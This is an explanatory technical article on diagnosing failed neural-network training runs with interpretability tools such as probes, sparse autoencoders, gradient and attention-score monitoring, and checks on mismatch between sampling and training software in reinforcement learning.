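# Interpretability as a debugging tool: looking inside neural networks to find out why training failed

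## Why a failed training run is hard to diagnose from outside

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on example after example. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can step through the code to the faulty line. This doesn't work for a badly trained network, because its errors come from many weights acting together. The cause may be a mistake in the data, a poorly chosen setting or a bug in the training software.

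Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally and why they behave as they do. Much of this work is for AI safety, and some is for scientific understanding. Engineers can also use the same methods for debugging, by reading a network's internal numbers, changing them, and using the results to work out why training went wrong.

### How training works

Training repeats one short cycle. The network receives a batch of examples and produces an output for each. A loss function turns these outputs into a single number, which is high when they are far from the desired ones. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Finally an optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

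new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a step size that the engineer chooses.

A language model's training examples are pieces of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and its task is to predict the next token. In the text "Ana has locker 12, Ben has locker 47, Cleo has locker 31. Ben's locker is number", the next token should be "47". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it is 1.61 if that probability is 0.2 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. Engineers watch the loss curve, which plots the average of such losses over the course of the run.

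Language models go through this cycle in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of enormous amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, wrote two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

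That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and the loss falls as the model learns to favour that response over the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

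The chain of training stages can be long. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the stages for Olmo 3, a family of open models: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, and SFT on step-by-step reasoning. The instruction-following version then went through another round of SFT, followed by DPO and RL. For the RL stage of the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with automatic checks scoring some answers and a language model judging others. Any of these datasets or scoring rules can contain a mistake.

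Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. If the checkpoint after SFT identifies Ben's locker correctly but the one after DPO does not, the fault arose during DPO.

### What there is to look at inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 activations, each perhaps 4,096 numbers long.

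A layer does not start afresh. It reads the running activation for a token and adds its own result to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. After any layer, the stream at one token equals the token's initial encoding plus everything that the layers so far have added:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The attention blocks carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each token. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the answer comes from the last position of the prompt after the final layer. In the locker prompt, attention therefore has to carry the number 47 from the middle of the text to the end. The last steps, called the readout, turn the activation there into an output. A researcher can check whether the number has arrived by training a probe, a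 small classifier that predicts some property from activations.

Single numbers within an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to help represent several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, because many concepts fit it but some have curved or scattered representations that no single direction captures.

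A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without a list of concepts to start from. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. The standard loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and z gives the strengths of the dictionary entries in use. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, an eightfold dictionary has 32,768 entries, called latents. One common variant lets only a fixed number of latents, such as 32, be active at once. A researcher reads the texts on which a latent is most active, then gives the latent a name such as "number in a list".

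Steering tests whether a feature affects behaviour. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction in the activations while the model runs, and watches the output. Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to decline requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to. If the output changes as expected, the direction has an effect, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

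### Four places where a fault can lie

Suppose that a model finishes the locker prompt with "31", which is Cleo's number.

The data, labels or rewards may be at fault. If the script that built the fine-tuning examples shifted the column of answers up by a row, the model has correctly learned from those examples to give the next person's number. In RL, a scoring program that accepts any number from the list would do similar damage by rewarding wrong answers.

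The data may instead have been fine and the optimisation may have failed. If the learning rate was too low or the run too short, the model may have learned only to answer with some number from the list, and "31" would be a guess.

A fault in the internal representation looks the same from outside. The activations hold three names and three numbers but don't encode which number belongs to which name, so no probe can recover Ben's number.

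Finally, the network may store the pairing, so that a probe easily finds 47, but the readout may give more weight to the number that came last. Laubrock found a real case of this with true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes recovered whether a statement was true at or near ceiling accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers.

The model gives the same wrong answer in all four cases, but the fixes have little in common. Correcting the labels does not fix a bad learning rate, and if the labels are shifted, a longer run only makes the model learn the error more thoroughly.

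Data and optimisation belong to the training process, while representation and readout belong to the finished network, so a full diagnosis often names one from each pair. In another of Laubrock's experiments, on judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, the cause was in the data and the effect in the readout. Laubrock added 2,000 judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. Checking the new examples for errors would have found nothing, because all their labels were correct.

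### Bugs that look like bad ideas

Broken software often stops with an error message, but a faulty training run usually continues because the optimiser adjusts the weights to whatever set-up it gets, including the faults. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* says of a misconfigured network, "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." Karpathy gives the example of an engineer who mirrors training images to get more data but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can still do fairly well because it can learn to detect mirrored images and flip its predictions for them.

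Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes an expensive example from the training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on a planned 11 trillion tokens. The loss fell smoothly and benchmark scores rose, but at about 1 trillion tokens the model was doing worse than its predecessor SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights and a poorer data mixture.

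The team had tested nearly every other change, which left tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights between GPUs. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without it, and the version with it performed worse. They then compared the weights from the two runs and found that both GPUs had started from the same random seed, so the two parts of each layer began with correlated values when they should have been independent. The fix changed one substantive line of code, and the team restarted the run. They had also used tensor parallelism in their preliminary 3-billion-weight experiments, and those results had "made sense". Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints for comparison, they might well have concluded that the new recipe was mediocre.

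Hardware faults can also damage a training run without crashing it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during language-model training, describes "silent degradation", in which small, systematic errors enter the gradients at every update. Monitoring for invalid numbers does not detect the fault, and a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to expose it. The damage becomes apparent over a full pretraining run.

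All this makes it hard to judge a new method that performs poorly. In *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, the engineer who blogs as jbetker (2023) counts whether an idea is bad or just badly implemented among the hardest questions of the daily job. DPO was also hard to judge at first. According to Lambert, it appeared in May 2023 but had produced no clearly influential model by the autumn. Several groups then had breakthroughs with it, all of which depended on a lower learning rate.

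Benchmarks can help reveal large faults. Lambert advises watching scores that post-training rarely changes, such as the knowledge test MMLU, because a badly broken set-up can lower them by 10 to 20 points. Smaller faults are hard to distinguish from noise. When the Olmo 3 team evaluated the same models three times, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, enough to obscure a bug that lowers scores by one point.

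### Testing outputs and testing internals

A behavioural test runs the model on chosen prompts and compares its answers with the correct ones. Such tests are fast, need few resources, and remain the way to find out whether a model does its job. They are weaker for diagnosis because, as Barez and colleagues stress, different computations can produce the same answers. A model that relies on a shortcut may score as well as one that has learned the task until the inputs change.

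The loss curve can also look virtually the same for two runs with opposite problems. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) constructs such a pair. In one run, the steps were so large that the weights jumped back and forth between the walls of a valley in the loss. In the other, the steps were so small that the weights barely moved. The first run needs a lower learning rate and the second a higher one, but someone who sees only the loss curve can't tell which change to make.

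In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) built a deliberately unsuitable network of 128 layers for recognising handwritten digits. With an added connection that bypassed the first half, the network trained and its loss looked normal. But probes at each layer revealed that the 64 bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

Internal tests require access to the activations, which users of a commercial model rarely have, and they take more researcher time than a benchmark. Their results are also easy to overinterpret. A probe can show that a piece of information is present, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention such as steering. Barez and colleagues note that even then, an explanation may cover only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour.

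Researchers have used interpretability for debugging for about a decade. Language researchers were fitting classifiers to activations by 2015, and Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016, partly to debug bad models. In 2021, Cockpit provided instruments for monitoring a network while it trains. By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights.

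### The order of work

Diagnosis starts with the run, because most silent bugs seem to be there. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, examines two collections of real bugs. Of the 27 silent bugs, 21 were outside what the tool can check, mostly in the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed-training code or the framework. The samples are small, but checking the run first can avoid wasting a week on a model's features when the data loader has shuffled the labels.

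If the training run is sound, the engineer tests whether the trained model lacks the information or cannot do the computation (a missing capability), or has what it needs but does not use it in its output (missing access). The engineer then looks for the step where the computation goes wrong. One method is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run of the model that succeeds into one that fails to see whether the answer changes. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage shows when the fault appeared, and tracing it to particular examples, labels or rewards shows why. The diagnosis remains a hypothesis until someone fixes the supposed cause, retrains the model and finds the fault gone.

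## Reading gradients, activations and attention scores when a run breaks

A broken run usually shows up first in the loss curve. The loss may never fall, it may jump and then recover (a spike), or it may climb and stay high (divergence). Each symptom has several possible causes. Measurements inside the network can narrow them down, but a few quicker checks come first.

### Checks that take minutes

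In the one-batch test, the engineer trains the network on the same few examples over and over. Karpathy's essay suggests as few as two. A working network can memorise them, so the loss should fall almost to zero. If it stalls, the fault is in the code or the settings, not in the difficulty of the task. For example, a layer may receive no gradient, or the learning rate may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

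A network memorises wrong labels as readily as right ones, so passing this test does not show that the data is correct. The engineer also has to look at the examples, ideally immediately before they enter the model, because a later step may cut off long texts or shift the labels by one place even when the raw files are fine. For a language model, this means turning a batch of token numbers back into text and reading it next to the targets. In the locker example, a reader would see at once that the target after "Ben's locker is number" is 31.

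The loss at the first step can also show a problem with the initial weights. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens should give each token a probability near 1/50,000, so its loss should start near ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. A much higher loss means the initial weights make the model confidently wrong.

Reinforcement learning needs a different test, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 40 answers to each problem in a mathematics dataset from a model with 1.5 billion weights. They kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can already solve each of these some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring training accuracy close to 100%. They suggest a pass mark of about 95%. Several popular algorithms failed this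 test, for a numerical reason explained below.

### Gradient size

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Engineers compute it for the whole network and for each layer. In a healthy run, the norms settle after the first phase of training, and no layer's norm is far from those of neighbouring layers.

Gradients can become far too small or too large as they pass backwards through the network, because each layer multiplies them. If each of 30 layers halves the gradient, only about a billionth of it reaches the first layer, which hardly learns. If each layer increases it by 50%, the gradient at the first layer is nearly 200,000 times too large. The usual remedies are better initial weights, normalisation layers (which rescale activations to a standard size) and connections that bypass layers, as the residual stream does. A gradient norm of exactly zero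 usually means that a layer is frozen or disconnected.

Most large runs also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its norm exceeds a threshold such as 1.0. The log should therefore record the norm before clipping, or every large gradient will look the same. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that an isolated spike in the norm may come from an unusually difficult batch, but treats persistent growth, repeated extreme values or a simultaneous rise in validation loss as evidence of instability. In jbetker's experience, weights that keep growing are often an earlier sign, and plotting each block of weights separately shows the growth sooner. The fix is a lower learning rate or stronger weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

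Very small gradients can also cause a fault. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a tiny constant ε. This normally keeps steps a useful size however small the gradients are. But if the typical gradient shrinks to the size of ε, the step falls to half its intended size, and at a tenth of ε it falls to about 9%. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this began to happen in a model with 4.8 billion weights at a high learning rate. Lowering ε from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

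Norms alone do not show whether the steps are too long or too short. Cockpit, the monitoring package Schneider and colleagues released for PyTorch, also measures the spread of gradients across examples and the curvature of the loss. The slope after a step helps too. If the loss is still falling in the direction of travel, the step was too short, and if it is rising, the step went past the lowest point. For large networks, Schneider and colleagues favour layer-by-layer summaries, because storing every example's gradients for the whole model takes a lot of memory. Their evidence comes from demonstration cases, and they suggest testing Cockpit further with a larger user study.

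### Spikes and rollbacks

The K2 Team's report *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of six open language models, contains unusually full records of loss spikes. The team measured how far each loss lay above its recent median:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

A spike began when z passed 5. In the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, many spikes were harmless. Half of the first-phase spikes that remained in the final run's history lasted four steps or fewer. In a much worse spike, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

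The gradient norm barely predicted spikes. A one-standard-deviation rise in its logarithm over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but rises 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The team thinks even the late rise may be part of the spike. This is compatible with jbetker's advice, which concerns gradient spikes that become more frequent before a run diverges. The norm may help judge the state of a run even though it can't predict the next spike.

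The standard response to a loss spike is to return to a checkpoint. The K2 Team's monitor did this automatically if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, thresholds chosen for that run. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Of the six restarts from step 199,500 that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within a few steps. When the team restarted from step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. If the replay used the same batches, bad text alone cannot explain the spike, and the fault was probably already in the weights or optimiser state at step 199,500. More spikes followed within a thousand steps, so the rollback let training continue but did not remove the cause.

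### Activation scale and dead units

Each layer's activations should settle into a stable range. Very high norms suggest that a network will soon fail, according to jbetker, who compares a network's norms with those of a baseline that trained well. Usually only a few layers diverge, which shows where to add normalisation or a penalty on large weights.

Large activations can be harmless. In most transformers, each block normalises its input, so the direction of the activation matters far more than its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that one entry can therefore grow very large with little effect on what the next block computes. Growth is a warning sign when it continues or coincides with loss spikes.

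An average over a layer can hide such growth, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. While training Step 3.5 Flash, a model of this kind, researchers found activations blowing up in a few experts in the deeper layers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) recommends tracking the ratio of the largest expert's activation norm to the median expert's. The team found that rescaling the experts' weights only delayed the growth, while capping the activations inside the experts stopped it.

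Other teams also cap activations. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its loss spikes to low numerical precision and to extreme activations in experts in the last three layers. When the team introduced a cap partway through training, the loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the cap, which is good evidence that the extreme values were harming training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cap used throughout training. Each MLP unit multiplies two values together, and the cap keeps one between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10.

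A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, the unit is called dead. It always outputs zero, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights and it usually cannot recover. A healthy unit is zero on some examples and active on others. When a large share of units stay at zero over thousands of examples, the likely causes are a learning rate that was too high or poor initial weights. Engineers lower the rate or switch to an activation function that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

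Many recent language models use smoother activation functions, with units that rarely die completely, but a router can fail in a related way by putting nearly all its weight on one expert for each token. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, measure this with entropy, which is high when the weight is spread out and zero when one expert has all of it. With 128 experts, the maximum entropy is ln 128, or about 4.85. The working models they examined ranged from about 49% to 94% of their maximum, so no single level marks a fault, but a sustained fall towards zero suggests one. Lowering the learning rate is a natural first response, since larger steps can increase an existing skew in the router's distribution.

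### Attention scores and saturation

An attention block contains several heads, each of which chooses which earlier tokens to draw information from. For every token, a head computes a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers. The score between two tokens is the query of one multiplied by the key of the other, entry by entry, summed and divided by √d. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

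weight_j = exp(score_j) / Σ_k exp(score_k)

Suppose that a head at the end of the locker prompt divides its attention between 47 and 31. If their scores are 2 apart, the larger weight p is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. p changes with the score gap at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.105 here. The gradient contains this factor, so training can still correct where the head attends. If the scores are 20 apart, the factor is about 2 in a billion, a condition called saturation. A head that puts nearly all its weight on 31 then receives almost no correction through these scores, however high the loss.

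Attention entropy measures the same thing for a whole row of weights:

entropy = −Σ_j weight_j × ln(weight_j)

With two tokens, the entropy of the attention weights is 0.69 nats when the weights are equal, 0.37 when the scores are 2 apart, and about 0.00000004 when they are 20 apart. A head that copies one particular number should have low entropy, so a low value in a single head is weak evidence of a problem. A collapse across a layer is more worrying. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that such collapses and unstable training occur together.

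This correlation alone does not show which causes which. Wortsman and colleagues forced attention scores to chosen sizes in a model with 10 million weights. The loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or MLP blocks. Scores still grew when they replaced softmax with another function, so saturation is probably a result of the growth, not its cause. The queries and keys were getting longer, and because a score multiplies one by the other, doubling the length of both quadruples the score.

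Earlier researchers had seen this problem in large models, including an image model with 22 billion weights. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small models by training them at high learning rates. Every run in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 diverged. They used the trend across model sizes to predict that a model with 4.8 billion weights would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained one at that rate, and it diverged.

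### The Kimi K2 case

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The company wanted to train it with the Muon optimiser. In its earlier tests, models trained with Muon had learned more from the same data than models trained with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial on a smaller model with 53 billion weights, in which the largest attention score soon passed 1,000. Scores that large usually led to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. This problem was more common with Muon than with AdamW.

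The Kimi team considered two existing fixes. One caps the attention scores directly, but the queries and keys behind the cap can keep growing. The other, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard length, but it did not suit Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention, which never builds the full keys when the model is in use.

The team therefore developed QK-Clip, which acts on the weights. After each optimiser step, it takes the largest score S that each head produced on the current batch and compares it with a threshold τ, set to 100. If S is larger, it computes

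γ = τ / S

and multiplies the weights that produce the head's queries and keys by √γ each. If a head reaches 400, for example, γ is 0.25, both sets of weights halve, and the same input would give a score of 100. Kimi K2 also has a positional part of the key that all heads share. QK-Clip leaves this part alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the whole of γ, so that correcting one head does not disturb the others.

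During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads triggered QK-Clip at least once. The largest attention score rose quickly to 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training, and then fell into a normal range. After that, QK-Clip had no effect. The full run of 15.5 trillion tokens had no loss spikes.

To check for side effects, the team trained two versions of a model with 3 billion weights, one with a much stricter threshold of 30. The loss curves were almost the same, and benchmark results showed no significant harm. The evidence that QK-Clip prevented spikes in Kimi K2 is less direct, because the team did not report a full-size run without it. The team hypothesizes that Muon is prone to the problem because its updates, which spread evenly over many directions, may be more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights.

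### Attention monitoring in 2026

*DriveZero* (2026) later supplied the missing comparison, though for a self-driving system. It reports loss spikes without QK-Clip and none with QK-Clip at a threshold of 1,000. The largest attention score was 995 with QK-Clip and 5,125 with QK-norm.

QK-norm can fail to contain the scores because many versions multiply the rescaled queries and keys by a learned factor. *IMU-1* (2026) gives a typical formula, with a learned gain γ (unrelated to the γ in QK-Clip):

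weights = softmax(γ × Q/RMS(Q) × Kᵀ/RMS(K))

RMS is the root mean square of the entries. The lengths of the queries and keys no longer affect the scores, but the scores still grow if γ grows. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a version of this problem in NVIDIA's model for tables of data. The learned factors kept growing while the training loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradient norm rose only later. The released model has no learned factors in its QK-norm.

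Normalising a whole layer at once can also let a few heads grow while the total stays in bounds. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening and reports that normalising each head separately consistently stopped it.

Readings from each layer can also show where a failure occurs. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), the trouble in a small GPT-2 model without normalisation layers was in blocks 8 to 11. The largest attention score was 40,000 at step 6,750 and reached 6.2 billion before the first invalid number appeared at step 6,781. A monitor that took a reading every hundred steps could have missed this final rise.

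Attention scores are hard to read frequently because most large runs use FlashAttention, fast software that never stores the full table of scores. Huang and colleagues therefore monitor how the query and key weights change over a window of steps. They deliberately reduced the precision of FlashAttention's gradient calculation in a model with 8 billion weights. In one such run, the weight changes became abnormally concentrated in a few directions about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling. Because this fault was deliberate, the warning may be shorter for natural ones.

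### When sampling and training software disagree

Reinforcement learning has a source of error that ordinary training does not. One program, built for fast text generation, produces the model's answers, and a separate training program computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update then treats the answers as if they had been sampled using the training program's probabilities.

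The signal to monitor is the gap for each token, which *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines as

δ = log p_train − log p_sample

In a healthy run, the difference between the probabilities that the sampling and training software assign to the same token stays close to zero. A few tokens with large differences can damage a run even when the average difference is small. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which most probabilities differed by about 0.001, but one token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and about 0.01 in the training software. The team now filters out tokens with large differences.

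Qi and colleagues traced the gap to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most language-model training uses. BF16 covers a very wide range of sizes but is imprecise. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in FP16, an older format whose largest number is only about 66,000. The wide range is useful in pretraining. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model's numbers have settled into a known range, and Qi and colleagues argue that finer precision is then more useful than a wide range.

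They tested this on their 1,460 solvable problems. With BF16, the standard algorithm GRPO reached a training accuracy of 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The gap between the two sets of probabilities grew before each collapse, so it may be an early warning. The only BF16 correction that stayed stable reached 95%. With FP16 in both sampling and training, a simpler algorithm reached 99%. Keeping BF16 for training but sampling in a 32-bit format also prevented collapse, but sampling took nearly three times as long. This is good evidence that rounding caused the failures, because changing only the precision removed them.

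Later results suggest the benefit of FP16 varies. *Relax* (2026) tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. The average gap fell from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and early learning was faster, but the final rewards were nearly the same. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also make the router choose different experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding explained the many small gaps in such a model, while disagreements over experts greatly enlarged the rare extreme ones. One remedy, routing replay, makes both programs use the same experts.

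Other fixes leave the gap in place and correct the update by multiplying each token's contribution by p_train/p_sample. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the sampling software gives it 0.01, its contribution is multiplied by 40. Weights this large make the gradient very noisy, so engineers cap them or discard the tokens, which introduces a small systematic error. Yu and colleagues use a tighter cap for tokens the model is confident about. Their method had the best average score among those they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

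### A healthy run can still teach the wrong thing

All these signals show whether training can adjust the weights properly, not whether the target is right. If the locker labels are shifted by a row, the network still passes the one-batch test, its loss falls smoothly, its gradients and activations stay in range, and the attention head that finds the number has suitably low entropy, even though it attends to Cleo's number instead of Ben's. Some faults in data or rewards don't show up in any training metric, and a model can make real progress while its loss stays flat. Finding out what the model has learned requires testing what information its activations contain.

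## Testing whether the model holds the information

If the training run was sound and the model still finishes the locker prompt with "31", the engineer needs to know whether the activations contain Ben's number. The usual tool is a probe. A probe is easy to train, but its score is harder to interpret, because the probe also learns from data and may reach the right answer largely on its own.

### How to train a probe

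The engineer first chooses a property that has a definite label in every example, such as the locker number of the person in the question. The engineer then runs the model on a few thousand prompts with different names and numbers and saves the activations at every layer. Keeping the model's weights fixed, the engineer trains a classifier on some of the prompts to predict the label from one layer's activations, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this at each layer shows where in the network the information becomes available.

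The standard probe is linear:

p = softmax(W h_ℓ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, W has one row of weights for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and p gives a probability for each label. With 50 possible locker numbers and activations of 4,096 entries, W contains 204,800 weights. Training raises the probability of the correct label, with the same kind of loss used to train language models.

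The probe should be simple because the prompt already contains the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Such a probe could solve the locker task by itself even if the model had learned nothing. A linear probe can only weight the entries and add them up, so the model must have done the rest of the computation. The model's own readout is also nearly linear, so a linear probe tests for information in a form the readout could use.

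### Choosing the layer, the token and the split

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 logical arguments. They used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each conclusion followed. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4, then rose through the middle layers and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16.

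Testing every layer and reporting the best one inflates the score, because the best layer wins partly by luck. Villuri and colleagues therefore chose the layer using only the training data. They got layer 18 in all 30 rounds of training and testing, and the final score was within 0.001 of the score without this precaution.

It also matters which token's activation is tested. In the locker prompt, the last token is the informative one. The activation at the first "Ben" can't contain 47, because 47 comes later in the text, and the activation at "47" contains it trivially.

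A random split of the examples is often too easy a test, because if near-copies of a prompt fall on both sides, the probe can memorise their wording. Villuri and colleagues had 30 argument structures, each written out for 20 topics, so they trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) probed models that take images as input, and kept all the noisy versions of an image in the same part of the data. For the locker task, the engineer could test the probe only on names and sentence patterns that were absent from its training set.

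### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a direct test of how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, the labels are random but consistent. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabel the whole dataset accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the label "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

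selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a probe picks the right locker number from 50 candidates 74% of the time, where chance is 2%. For the control task, the engineer gives each name a fixed random number, so Ben's label is always 8, whatever number the prompt gives him. An identical probe trained on these labels scores 30%. The selectivity is 74 − 30 = 44 points, so the first probe's score is unlikely to come from memorising a number for each name. If the control score had been 70%, the 74% would be very weak evidence that the model holds the locker number.

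Chance is also a misleadingly low baseline because a probe that recovered the three numbers listed in each prompt, but not who owns which locker, would still be right a third of the time. The 74% score is well above that too.

The control task only works if the same names appear in training and testing. If the split puts different names in each, the control score drops to chance, and the split itself rules out this kind of memorising.

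Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, by having them label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. The MLP probes below have one hidden layer, which lets them learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

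The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so it used its extra capacity almost entirely for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but the common dropout method, which randomly disables units during training, did not.

The MLP also often mislabelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them into a judgement that ELMo had not made.

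*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on the control task and had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although other tests had favoured it. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes of the same kind than as an absolute grade.

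The control should also test for the specific shortcut the engineer is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

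### Measuring the effort a probe needs

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it was to extract the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty as the number of bits that a sender with both the activations and the labels would need to transmit the labels to a receiver with only the activations.

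In their simpler version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. They use its predictions to encode the next, larger block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

Here n₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. With 50 locker numbers, each label in the first block takes 5.64 bits to encode. Once the probe gives the correct number a probability of 0.5, a label takes 1 bit. The total is therefore small if the probe learns the rule from a few examples, and large if it has to memorise individual cases.

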